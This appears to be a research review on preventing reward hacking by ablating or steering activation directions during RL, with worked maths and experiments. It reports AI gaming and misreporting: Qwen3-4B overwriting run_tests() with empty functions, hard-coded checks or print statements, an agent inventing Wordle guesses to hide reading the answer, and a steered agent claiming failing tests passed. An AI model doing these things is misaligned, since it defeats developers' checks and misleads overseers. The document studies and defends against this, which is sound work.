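# Removing internal directions during training to prevent reward hacking

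## Reward hacking, activations and the argument for removing a direction

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score in training without doing what the designers of the score wanted. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For instance, a coding model may learn to switch off the tests that grade its programs. Developers mostly respond by repairing the tests or penalising the cheating answers they catch. Some researchers propose to intervene inside the model instead. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, and many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of those lists. If one direction is associated with cheating, blocking it during training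 might keep the model from learning to cheat. The same idea extends to sycophancy and deception.

### Three behaviours that overlap

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking through two quantities. The proxy reward r̃(x, y) is the score that an answer y to a prompt x receives in training. The true objective r\*(x, y) is what the developers want, and nobody observes it directly. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves a model towards answers that score high on r̃ but do worse on r\*. Experiments need a measurable substitute for r\*, so their "true reward" is usually the score under an evaluation without the loophole.

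Definitions of reward hacking vary in strictness. The survey credits Skalse and colleagues with a formal definition, under which optimising the proxy must strictly lower the expected true reward. This excludes a model that cheats only on problems it could never have solved, because cheating doesn't lower its true reward. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses a looser definition, satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, which is closer to what most experimenters count as reward hacking.

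Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to side with the user's beliefs or stated positions even when they are wrong. Wang and colleagues class it as a kind of reward hacking because developers build rewards from human ratings. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on the ratings learns that preference, and reinforcement learning then amplifies agreement. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a medical chat task where sycophancy and reward hacking overlap completely, since the reward depends partly on flattering the user. But a model can also learn deference from the text it imitates, without any reward for it, and some reward hacks, such as disabling a test, involve no flattery.

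Deception is harder to define because it concerns what a model hides. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, uses the word for cases where a model strategically conceals its behaviour or how it got a result. Its example is an agent playing the word game Wordle that reads the answer from a file, then makes up plausible guesses to hide this. *RH-Detect* counts deception as one of five forms of reward hacking. That suits a benchmark of cheating, but deception and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model that bluffs in a card game on the user's instructions deceives its opponent without hacking a reward. Cheating can also be done openly, as when a model replaces a test with an empty function and writes in a comment that the function is a placeholder.

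These boundaries matter for removing a direction because researchers usually estimate directions from examples they have sorted into "hack" and "not hack". *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) illustrates how much the definition of a hack can change a result. One of its tasks rewards targeted sycophancy. A broad definition counts any sycophancy for reasons other than truth as the hack, while a narrow one requires the model to sort users by how much they trust it and answer the groups differently. The models' written reasoning disclosed the hack much less often under the narrow definition.

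### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the ranking, with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The error bars are wide, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, also at 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

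A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks probably doesn't carry over to every other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested agents built from six frontier models. When the instructions made clear that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's own cybersecurity tests. The rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI takes this to mean that the details of training substantially shape the behaviour, which is some encouragement for people who want to fix it during training. AISI doesn't use "cheating" to imply an intent to deceive, since models often described the forbidden action afterwards as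 allowed, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

### The overwrite-tests loophole

None of those systems is convenient for experiments on activations, and most of the research uses much smaller models. Aria Wong, a fellow of the MATS research programme, built one test case that comes up repeatedly for *Steering RL Training*, with Neel Nanda and Josh Engels as advisers. In it, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, must solve medium and hard exercises from the programming site LeetCode.

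Each prompt ends with the statement that the model's solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The environment has its own run_tests(), a list of test cases that raise an error when the solution gives a wrong result. In Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name, so if the model's answer contains a function called run_tests(), the environment grades with that function instead. If that function contains only "pass", any solution passes. The prompt doesn't mention this. Wong argues that the flaw resembles mistakes researchers make when building coding environments.

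An answer counts as a hack if its code passes the model's own run_tests() but fails the real tests. The hack rate is the share of answers that are hacks. A correct answer that also defines its own run_tests() is counted separately, as an attempt.

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or attempted to hack 0.09% of the time. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning with the loophole open, it hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it gave a correct answer but also overwrote the tests. The model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run and used it in several ways. Some answers returned immediately without testing anything, some checked only a few cases whose results the model had hard-coded, and others printed the test values instead of comparing them.

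Wong's controls make it unlikely that the model simply misread the prompt as a request to write tests. The same training with the loophole closed left the hack rate at about 0%. The evaluation drew the function's name at random from ten similar ones, so the model had not just memorised a string. In another variant, the prompt explained that run_tests() raises an error if any test fails, and the model still learned to hack, though only about 21% of the time. That variant was run once, while the main result comes from three runs.

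*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, with this loophole and with another that encourages the model to hard-code the visible examples. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts (complete answers the model generates during training) are hacks. Onset varied a good deal between training recipes, and also between repeated runs of the same recipe. A higher initial hack rate did not reliably lead to earlier onset. So if someone blocks a direction in one run and sees no hacking by step 200, the block may have worked, or the run may have been a slow one. Telling these apart requires repeated runs with and without the block.

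### How a rare hack becomes the usual answer

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce written examples, while in reinforcement learning it learns from scores on its own answers. In both cases, researchers often freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter adds a product BA, where B has few columns and A has few rows, so the model computes with W + BA. Wong used rank 32, which means B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. If W is 2,000 by 2,000, it has 4 million entries, while B and A together have 128,000. The adapter can change that matrix's output along at most 32 directions.

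The reinforcement learning method in these experiments is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, 16 in Wong's runs. Each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, and GRPO turns the reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a successful hack also reinforces the tokens that did not contribute to it.

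Deng and colleagues give a reward of 0.5 points if the code compiles, and 3 more if it passes either the real tests or the model's own replacement. If fifteen answers to a hard problem compile but fail the tests, and one overwrites the tests, each failure gets 0.5 and the hack gets 3.5. The mean is 0.6875 and the standard deviation is about 0.73, so the hack has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. Once half of the group hacks, the advantage of a hack falls to 1. When all sixteen do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the prompt.

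GRPO therefore gives a success the largest advantage when successes are rare in its group, and a correct solution would get the same advantage as the hack. On hard problems, few correct solutions compete with the hack. Deng and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why, in their runs, a curriculum that started with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. At the starting rate of 0.09%, with 256 answers per batch, the model attempts the hack about once every four or five steps. Not every attempt succeeds, but a few successes are enough for training to reinforce the hack.

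### Taking a direction out of an activation

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, keeps one vector of activations for each token of text. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers get the results of earlier ones mainly through this stream, and its value after the last layer determines the next token. In models of this size, the vector has thousands of entries.

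A direction is a unit vector d in this space whose component rises and falls with some concept or behaviour. The component of an activation h along d is the dot product h·d. To remove it, one subtracts it:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

For example, in two dimensions, let d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and h = (5, 5). Then h·d = 3 + 4 = 7, the part to subtract is 7d = (4.2, 5.6), and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along d, since h′·d = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The subtraction doesn't change whatever the model represented at right angles to d. Little is left here because h pointed almost entirely along d, but a vector with thousands of entries usually has far more left over.

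Setting the component to zero in this way while the model runs is called directional ablation. The code that does this, called a hook, changes the activations but not the weights. If the hook is in place during training, backpropagation through it applies the same projection to the gradient, so the gradient that reaches earlier layers through the hook has no component along d. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on those layers to write more or less along d. What they write along d can still change as a side effect, because training still updates the same weights for other reasons.

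### The argument in five premises

Blocking a direction is attractive because, if it worked, it would require neither a list of loopholes nor a detector that catches each bad answer. Deng and colleagues point out that repairing every loophole gets harder as training environments grow more complex, and that including a monitor in the reward may teach a model to hide its hacks from the monitor. *Steering RL Training* mentions two earlier techniques of this kind, concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering, which had shown promise in supervised fine-tuning. It adds that there was less work on reinforcement learning, where the hack keeps earning reward whatever happens inside the model.

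For a block during training to yield a model that does the task and doesn't hack, five things have to hold.

1. A direction tracks the behaviour. The component along d has to be reliably different when the model hacks, or the formula deletes something arbitrary. It also has to cover the variety of hacks. A direction that responds to empty test functions but not to hard-coded answers would leave Qwen3-4B with several of the tricks that it found.

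2. The behaviour depends on the direction. A component can go up whenever the model hacks and still do nothing to bring the hack about, much as a thermometer goes up with a fever. It might register only that the answer contains a function with a test-like name. Dependence without tracking would be no use either: hacking in Python also depends on whatever the model needs to write Python at all.

3. Training that cannot use the direction finds no substitute. The block does nothing to the reward. A hack that comes about by way of some other direction still earns its 3 points and, while such hacks are rare, an advantage close to 4. The residual stream has thousands of other directions, and layers after the hook can write along d again.

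4. The intended task does not need the direction. To write a correct solution, a model has to work out what the tests will check, and the same representation may serve honest code and a fake test alike. Zero may also be an unusual value. If ordinary, honest answers have a component of 2 along d, the hook disturbs those as well.

5. The effect lasts when the block is lifted. People will normally run the finished model without the hook. Since the gradient through the hook gave the earlier layers no reason to write less along d, they may go on writing as much as before, and the later layers may respond to it as soon as it gets through. A developer who keeps the hook in place for good can do without this premise, but then pays any cost to the intended task each time the model runs.

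The hack rate can be low even if some of these premises are false. If the block damages the model so badly that it can't write any working function, it won't write a fake run_tests() either. A low rate with the hook still in place also doesn't test the fifth premise. An experiment on the whole argument therefore has to measure both hacking and ordinary coding skill, first with the hook in place and again after it is removed.

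## Finding a direction and testing whether the behaviour depends on it

The first two of the five premises are that some direction tracks hacking and that hacking depends on it. Researchers can test both on an already trained model by changing its activations while it generates text, which takes far less compute than retraining it. They first need to find a direction, and the method they use largely determines what that direction represents.

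### Three ways to get a direction

The simplest way is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on texts that have some property (+) and on texts that lack it (−), record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

d = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻), scaled to length 1

To find a direction, Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one concept. In one pair, a speaker whose metric rewards closing tickets decides either to close them without fixing anything or to fix the underlying problem. Subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for the other cancels whatever the two share.

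The direction found depends on which examples are contrasted. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) sorted sentences from a coding agent's reasoning into those that head for a hack, those that decline one, and the rest. Hacking and declining sentences differed from the rest partly in the same way, and their two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the agent acts, so contrasting hacks with everything else would have given a direction that partly reflected that the agent was about to act. Meek and colleagues therefore subtracted the declining direction from the hacking one.

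A second way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that computes w·h + b from the activation h and labels the text a hack if the result is positive. The weights w, scaled to length 1, serve as the direction. A probe often sorts examples better than the difference of means because it can use one part of the activation to cancel noise in another, but this can make its weights a worse direction to remove. Suppose hacking raises the first of two coordinates by 1 and leaves the second alone, and the coordinates have Gaussian noise with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The best linear classifier then weights the coordinates as (1, −0.9), or about (0.74, −0.67) at length 1. Ablating that direction from the hacking signal (1, 0) leaves (0.45, 0.50), which is two thirds as long as the original signal, whereas ablating the difference of means, (1, 0), removes the signal completely.

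The third way starts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

For any one token, most of the strengths fᵢ are zero. Each SAE latent has its own direction dᵢ, and researchers look for latents that are active on hacks. They can build the dictionary without writing contrasting examples, but they still have to work out which of its thousands of latents matter. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, apply a linear classifier to the latents to score each token for hacking. The training method BLOCK-EM instead picks latents by their causal effect on the behaviour.

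### Correlation, sufficiency and necessity

When someone calls a direction "the reward hacking direction", they may be making any of three claims:

1. Correlation: the component along d is higher when the model hacks. The usual measure is AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen hack has a higher component than a randomly chosen non-hack. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.
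2. Sufficiency: adding d to the activations makes the model hack more.
3. Necessity: taking d away makes the model stop.

Correlation and necessity correspond to the first two premises. Sufficiency is good evidence that the direction has some effect, but a model may have other ways to hack.

In practice, a score can distinguish a model trained to hack from a harmless one without ranking models by how much they hack. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned adapters for a Qwen model on different mixtures of harmless examples and reward hacks. They then let the model act in a text game with dishonest options, such as choosing an easy grader. The adapter trained only on hacks had the highest average hack score, 0.966, but only 1.9% of its actions were exploits. An adapter trained on an even mixture scored 0.894, and 45% of its actions were exploits.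 Wilhelm and Kao had designed the score to distinguish the hack-only adapter from a harmless one, and it did.

Tests of necessity also differ, because "taking d away" can mean several operations. If an activation has a component of 7 along d, directional ablation sets it to 0, subtracting 10d sets it to −3, and capping it at 2 lowers it to 2. The cap would leave a component of 1 unchanged. Subtraction is the most common operation and the hardest to interpret, because subtracting enough of d adds the opposite concept as well as removing the original. For example, a strong push towards caution might stop a model from hacking even if a lack of caution did not contribute to the hacking.

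### Shortcut-taking, deception and evaluation awareness

Wu and Tang give the clearest comparison of candidate concepts. They studied Phi-4-mini-instruct (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both trained by reinforcement learning on LeetCode problems in an environment where the model could rewrite run_tests(). For each of three concepts, they wrote 80 sentence pairs on topics other than programming, used 60 to extract a direction and held out 20 to validate it. They took the activation at the last token of each sentence, from layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network.

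The concepts were shortcut-taking (reaching for easy but illegitimate solutions), deception (deliberately misleading an evaluator) and evaluation awareness (knowing that a grader will check the output). Each concept's direction classified all 20 validation pairs correctly.

The shortcut direction tracked hacks better than the deception and evaluation awareness directions. Its average component rose with the hack rate during training, and stayed flat in runs where the model could not rewrite the tests. It separated hacks from other answers with an AUC of 97.0, compared with 51 to 57 for control directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. The deception component rose only modestly, and its values for hacks and non-hacks overlapped considerably. The evaluation awareness component rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama.

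In these models the deception component is not much higher when the model overwrites the tests than when it doesn't, so deleting it would remove little of what distinguishes the two cases. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop hacking by removing "deception". It makes sense for this hack, because replacing a test with a print statement requires no concealment, and Wu and Tang's deception sentences are about hidden agendas and secret intentions. The component might rise more in a hack that involves a cover-up, such as the one with the invented Wordle guesses. The hacks could also depend on the component despite the weak correlation.

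The names of the directions may also be misleading. The published "shortcut" examples are about scoring well on metrics, evaluations by evaluators, and surveys without doing the work. "Gaming a measure" would describe them at least as well, and it is less surprising that a direction for gaming measures tracks reward hacking. The controls show that not just any direction separates the answers, but they don't include a direction for code that contains a test function. Every hack in this environment contains one.

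Wu and Tang also extracted the three directions again after training, both from models that had learned to hack and from models that had not. The cosine similarity with the original directions was at least 0.99 in every case. A developer could therefore extract a direction before training and expect it to mean much the same thing afterwards. However, nothing in those runs put pressure on the model to represent the concept differently, as a block or a penalty might. Wu and Tang then used the shortcut direction during training and did not ablate it in a finished model, so their AUC is evidence only of correlation.

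In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fitted a monitor to GPT-OSS-20B's activations before the model had learned to hack, using examples of hacking and honest coding written by another model. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the unchanged monitor identified hacking tokens in the trained model's own answers with an AUROC of 0.995, better than a linear probe and a difference of means fitted to the same examples. The monitor is a small network that reads the whole history of activations, so its advantage is some evidence that a single fixed direction misses part of the signal.

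### A direction for a task that is going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, built a direction without any examples of hacking. They had three models write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, that were going either well or badly. The stories had to show this through concrete details, without stating it or mentioning feelings. The "going badly" direction is the difference between the two sets' mean activations. To check it, they told each model that its fix had failed N times and that the test run took M seconds. The component along this direction rose with N, levelling off at around ten failures, while M had no comparable effect.

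The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task, so a model can pass only by cheating. Over the ten turns before a hack, the component rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In runs without a hack, it rose by 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.77. The level itself was less informative, since 73% of the runs that never cheated at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

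Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then subtracted the direction from the model's activations as it worked, in amounts measured as a fraction of the activation's length. On a task where the unsteered model cheated 97% of the time, cheating fell to 83% at a fraction of 0.125, 39% at 0.25, 10% at 0.375 and zero at 0.5. On another task, where the unsteered rate was 41%, adding the direction raised cheating to 75% and then 87%. Changing the direction therefore moved Qwen's cheating rate both ways, although each set of results comes from one programming task.

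At a dose of 0.25 the side effects were small. Scores on four general benchmarks stayed within two points, and the agent still identified the contradiction in the tests but kept trying honest fixes for longer. In 13 of 20 episodes at a dose of 0.5, the agent repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed, right after reading that they had failed. Among runs without a hack, the share of replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradiction fell from 99% at 0.25 to 10% at 0.5. So at least part of the perfect score comes from the model no longer detecting its own failures, which leaves it no reason to cheat. The same model solved the ordinary version of the task in 20 of 20 episodes, so a normal test of coding skill would have missed the problem.

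Even the moderate dose is about ten times the natural rise before a hack. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues accept that natural variation along the direction probably explains only part of the cheating. Their experiment shows that a strong push away from "going badly" suppresses hacks, but not that Qwen would stop hacking if the component merely stayed at its usual level.

The direction also combines an emotional part with a remainder about the state of the task. The emotional part alone cut cheating to 33%, and the remainder cut it to 70%. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting the whole direction lowered cheating on ImpossibleBench from 42% to 20% at the highest dose. It made no significant difference on another benchmark, where cheating meant copying a competitor's work and the instructions didn't clearly forbid it.

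### Capping and steering coding agents

Meek and colleagues tried to disturb the model less. They observed that hacks by Qwen3.5-27B tend to follow brief spikes along the hacking direction, so they capped the component at a threshold τ and left lower values alone:

h′ = h − max(0, h·d − τ)d

They fitted the direction on 24 long agent runs and tested it on 30 other tasks, each run twice. Every task had an impossible version to measure hacking and an original version to measure skill.

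| Intervention | Hacked impossible tasks | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Subtract 8d | 0% | 70% |
| Add an optimised vector, strength 16 | 0% | 82% |
| Written principles in the prompt | 2% | 77% |

The cap at 0 is the closest to directional ablation, since it removes positive components and leaves negative ones unchanged. It removed well over half of the hacking with no visible drop in the solve rate. The lower caps push the model towards the "declining" end of the direction. This also favours finishing sooner, because sentences in which the agent declines a hack often also say that it will submit what it has. With 60 runs per row, the 90% intervals on the solve rates extend roughly ten points either way, so a loss of five points would be hard to detect.

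The optimised vector shows that a vector can stop the behaviour without matching anything recognisable that the model uses to produce it. Meek and colleagues used gradient descent to find a vector that made sentences such as "I should not reward hack" more likely. When they translated it into the words it promotes, the result was mostly meaningless, whereas the difference of means gave words like "trick" and "disguise". The written principles worked nearly as well as any vector, but adding a sentence that told the agent to ignore them removed most of the benefit.

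*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, reports a much larger loss in performance. It extracts a "cheating direction" from a coding model and subtracts it on 103 ImpossibleBench tasks. Subtracting the direction only while the model reads the prompt lowered cheating from 7.8% to 3.8% and legitimate solutions from 23.3% to 12.6%. Both rates roughly halved, as one would expect if the steering just made the model worse at writing code that passes. Subtracting the direction throughout the answer was more selective, with cheating at 1.0% and legitimate solutions at 13.5%. The counts are small, however, since this drop in cheating is from about eight cases to one.

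The thesis concludes that whether the model cheats is largely determined while it processes the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* found that steering on the prompt's tokens gave a better combination of hack rate and accuracy than steering on the answer's tokens, which supports a similar view. The thesis's own comparison is less one-sided. On the tasks where its model cheated most, steering on the prompt alone eliminated cheating, and the model legitimately solved 31.3% of tasks. With steering throughout, the model cheated on 6.3% and legitimately solved 50%.

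Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered their hacking version of GPT-OSS-20B by nudging activations towards a lower monitor score whenever the score exceeded 0.5. On 64 problems, detected hacking fell from 37.5% to zero. The model kept all twelve of its correct solutions and gained two, but more of its runs ended without an answer.

### A direction for giving in to the user

The most careful test for sycophancy found the weakest effect. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked eight models factual questions and then objected to the answers. They found a direction by comparing "flips", where a model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, with cases where the same model held firm on the same question against a different objection. Using the same question keeps its difficulty from affecting the comparison.

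The researchers decided in advance that a usable direction must reach an AUROC of 0.70 on questions not used to fit it and beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. They ablated the direction at every layer in three of the models.

| Model | AUROC | Usable | Change in flip rate after ablation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | no | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | no | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
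| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | no | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | yes | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | yes | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.569 | no | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | no | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | yes | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |

No model below 7 billion parameters had a usable direction. The same procedure found a direction for the presence of an objection perfectly in all eight models, so the method was working. A search through individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, didn't find a signal that was missing from the residual stream.

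In Qwen2.5 7B, ablation cut flips from 17.8% to 13.0%, or by about a quarter, so the rest have some other cause. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablation had no effect, even though the direction had passed both tests. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that statistical significance doesn't show that a model uses a direction, and that the quality of the separation is a better guide. The Llama result supports the first conclusion well. The second rests on only three models, and the interval for Qwen2.5 1.5B is wide enough to include an effect as large as the 7B model's.

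They also point out a flaw in their own contrast. Two cases from the same question always involve different kinds of objection, such as a plain doubt and an emotional appeal, so the direction may partly reflect the wording of the objection. In a later check, directions fitted within each kind of objection all pointed broadly the same way, so wording is probably not the whole explanation.

Many experiments on blocking directions during training use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. If capitulation is typical of sycophancy, some of those models may have no good direction to block.

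### Why a placebo direction matters

Steering can reduce hacking because the direction carried something that hacking depends on, or because any steering of that strength changes how the model works. Comparing the result with a placebo direction, which is random or irrelevant but otherwise treated identically, helps to distinguish these explanations.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B programming problems to solve itself, but it could call a forbidden function that returned the answer. Subtracting the "going badly" direction lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. Of two random directions subtracted at the same strength, one left cheating at 18.7% and the other cut it to 0.7%. The second also tripled the length of the model's output and raised honest solutions to 60%. Cheating apparently fell because the model reasoned for longer and solved more problems itself. Under the rule the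 researchers had set beforehand, the effect of "going badly" in this model was not specific to that direction.

Two placebos were barely enough, because with only one, the researchers would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which they drew. Averaging the two gives a cheating rate of about 10%, which makes the real direction look better than chance and hides how differently the placebos behaved.

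Random directions can also be too weak a control, especially for ablation. In a space with n dimensions, ablating a random direction removes on average 1/n of an activation's squared length, or 0.025% when n is 4,000. A direction along which real concepts vary usually accounts for much more of that length, so ablating it does more damage whatever concept it represents. In Gemma, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the random push to the natural spread of activations along each direction, and the random push then had no significant effect. Another possible control is a direction for an irrelevant concept. In Qwen, a random direction left cheating at its starting rate, but subtracting "nostalgia" lowered cheating from 97% to 83%. By that comparison, perhaps 14 of the 58 points by which "going badly" lowered cheating had little to do with the task going badly.

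Meek and colleagues didn't test a control direction, so their results don't show whether the effect came from the content of the hacking direction or from intervening on layer 35 at all. Aamir and Bin Adil's negative control was a poor direction in a different model. Ablating a random or irrelevant direction in Qwen2.5 7B itself would have been a stronger control.

### Why training may go differently

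All of these tests hold the weights fixed, so the model can't adjust to the intervention. During reinforcement learning the model can adjust, because any hack that gets past the intervention still earns reward.

A block that shows no hacks when tested on a finished model could still let through enough hacks for training to amplify. Suppose a block holds the true hack rate at 1%. A test of 60 runs, the size Meek and colleagues used, would then find no hacks about 55% of the time. In the overwrite-tests experiment, the same rate would mean two or three hacks per training step. That is roughly eleven times as many as Qwen3-4B attempted at the start, and those early attempts were enough for it to learn to hack.

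Fine-tuning can also change what a direction does. Wilhelm and Kao subtracted their reward-hack direction from several adapters built on the same Qwen model. This clearly reduced exploits in some of the mixed adapters, but not in every adapter. Subtracting it only above a threshold worked less consistently.

A failed test on a finished model also doesn't prove that a block would fail during training, because the early hacks may depend on something that the model no longer needs once it has learned to hack. In Wu and Tang's runs, the models first rewrote the tests with real checks, which their own solutions then failed. They mostly gave up on this after about ten steps, tried to solve the problems honestly, and returned to hacking from around step 25 with print statements that check nothing. A direction taken from the finished model reflects the print statements and might have little to do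 with the earlier attempts.

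## Removing a direction from activations while the model trains

The simplest way to block a direction during training is to run the ablation hook at every training step and remove it after training. The hook affects learning both because later layers compute with the altered activation and because the gradient passes back through the hook to earlier layers.

### The gradient through a hook

Directional ablation is multiplication by a matrix:

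h′ = Ph, with P = I − ddᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and ddᵀ projects any vector onto d. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, so a small change ε in h′ changes the loss by g·ε. A small change ε in h changes h′ by Pε, and so changes the loss by g·(Pε), which equals (Pg)·ε because P is symmetric. The gradient that reaches h is therefore Pg, which has no component along d because Pd = d − d = 0.

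Suppose again that d = (0.6, 0.8), and let the gradient be g = (1, 0). Without a hook, its component along d is 0.6, and training pushes the earlier layers to write less along d. With the hook, the gradient becomes (1, 0) − 0.6d = (0.64, −0.48), whose component along d is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0.

At least for plain gradient descent, and ignoring normalisation layers, training doesn't strengthen how the weights write d just before the hook or read it just after. Suppose a matrix W adds Wx to the residual stream just before the hook. One gradient descent step with step size η changes W by −η(Pg)xᵀ. Since d·Pg = 0, the component of Wx along d stays the same for any given x. A matrix V that reads h′ just after the hook changes by −ηe(h′)ᵀ, where e is the gradient at V's output. Since h′·d = 0, V's response to d also stays the same.

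*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts removing a direction d with penalizing it. Removal sets the activations' component along d to zero at the hooked layer, regardless of the weights. The loss has no term for avoiding d, so there is no coefficient to tune.

### What is still there when the hook comes off

A hook freezes the model's use of d but doesn't remove it, so taking the hook off should roughly restore the original behaviour. That would be a success for Qwen3-4B, which almost never overwrote the tests before training. It would be less of a success for the models that Wu and Tang trained, which attempted to rewrite the tests in a large share of their answers from the first step.

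The component can also drift because W's input changes as earlier layers learn, even if W still writes the same amount along d for the same input. The optimiser can cause drift too. Most researchers train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, every weight therefore moves by about the same amount, in the direction opposite to its gradient's sign. The gradient (0.64, −0.48) then produces a step proportional to (−1, 1), which has a component of −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 along d. The component rises even though the gradient had none along d. Such changes may largely cancel out over many steps, but the loss can't correct them while the hook is on.

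The matrix A in a low-rank adapter usually starts with random numbers, so an adapter placed after the hook already responds to d a little. Training changes B for other reasons, which also changes how the adapter responds to d once the hook is removed.

A hook at one layer also leaves the model able to use d at other layers. One layer before the hook can write along d, and a second can read this and pass the information on in a different direction before the hook removes d. Layers after the hook can write along d again. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which ablates a direction in a finished model, removes it at all 80 layers. Doing this throughout training prevents more of this, but it assumes that the vector means the same thing at every layer, and the extra hooks delete something else wherever that is false.

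### Fine-tuning on fixed examples

Most experience with such hooks comes from work on emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start praising dictators when asked unrelated questions.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Researchers choose unwanted directions, project them out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, and then evaluate the model without the projection. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this made emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly ten times rarer in a coding model with 32 billion parameters, and about six times rarer in Mistral-Small-24B. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee,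 Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports that with the method's stronger variant, misaligned answers from the 32B model fell from 4.0% to 0.5%. The rate at which the model wrote the insecure code it was supposed to learn also fell, from 93.9% to 84.8%.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried hooks of this kind on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a dataset of bad medical advice. They took the direction from the weight changes of an ordinary fine-tune, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 1.3%.

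In these experiments, the blocked behaviour is a side effect of what the model is trained to do. A model can reproduce insecure code perfectly without praising dictators, so training puts little pressure on it to produce the misbehaviour another way. That pressure is greater in reward hacking, because the blocked behaviour is what earns the reward.

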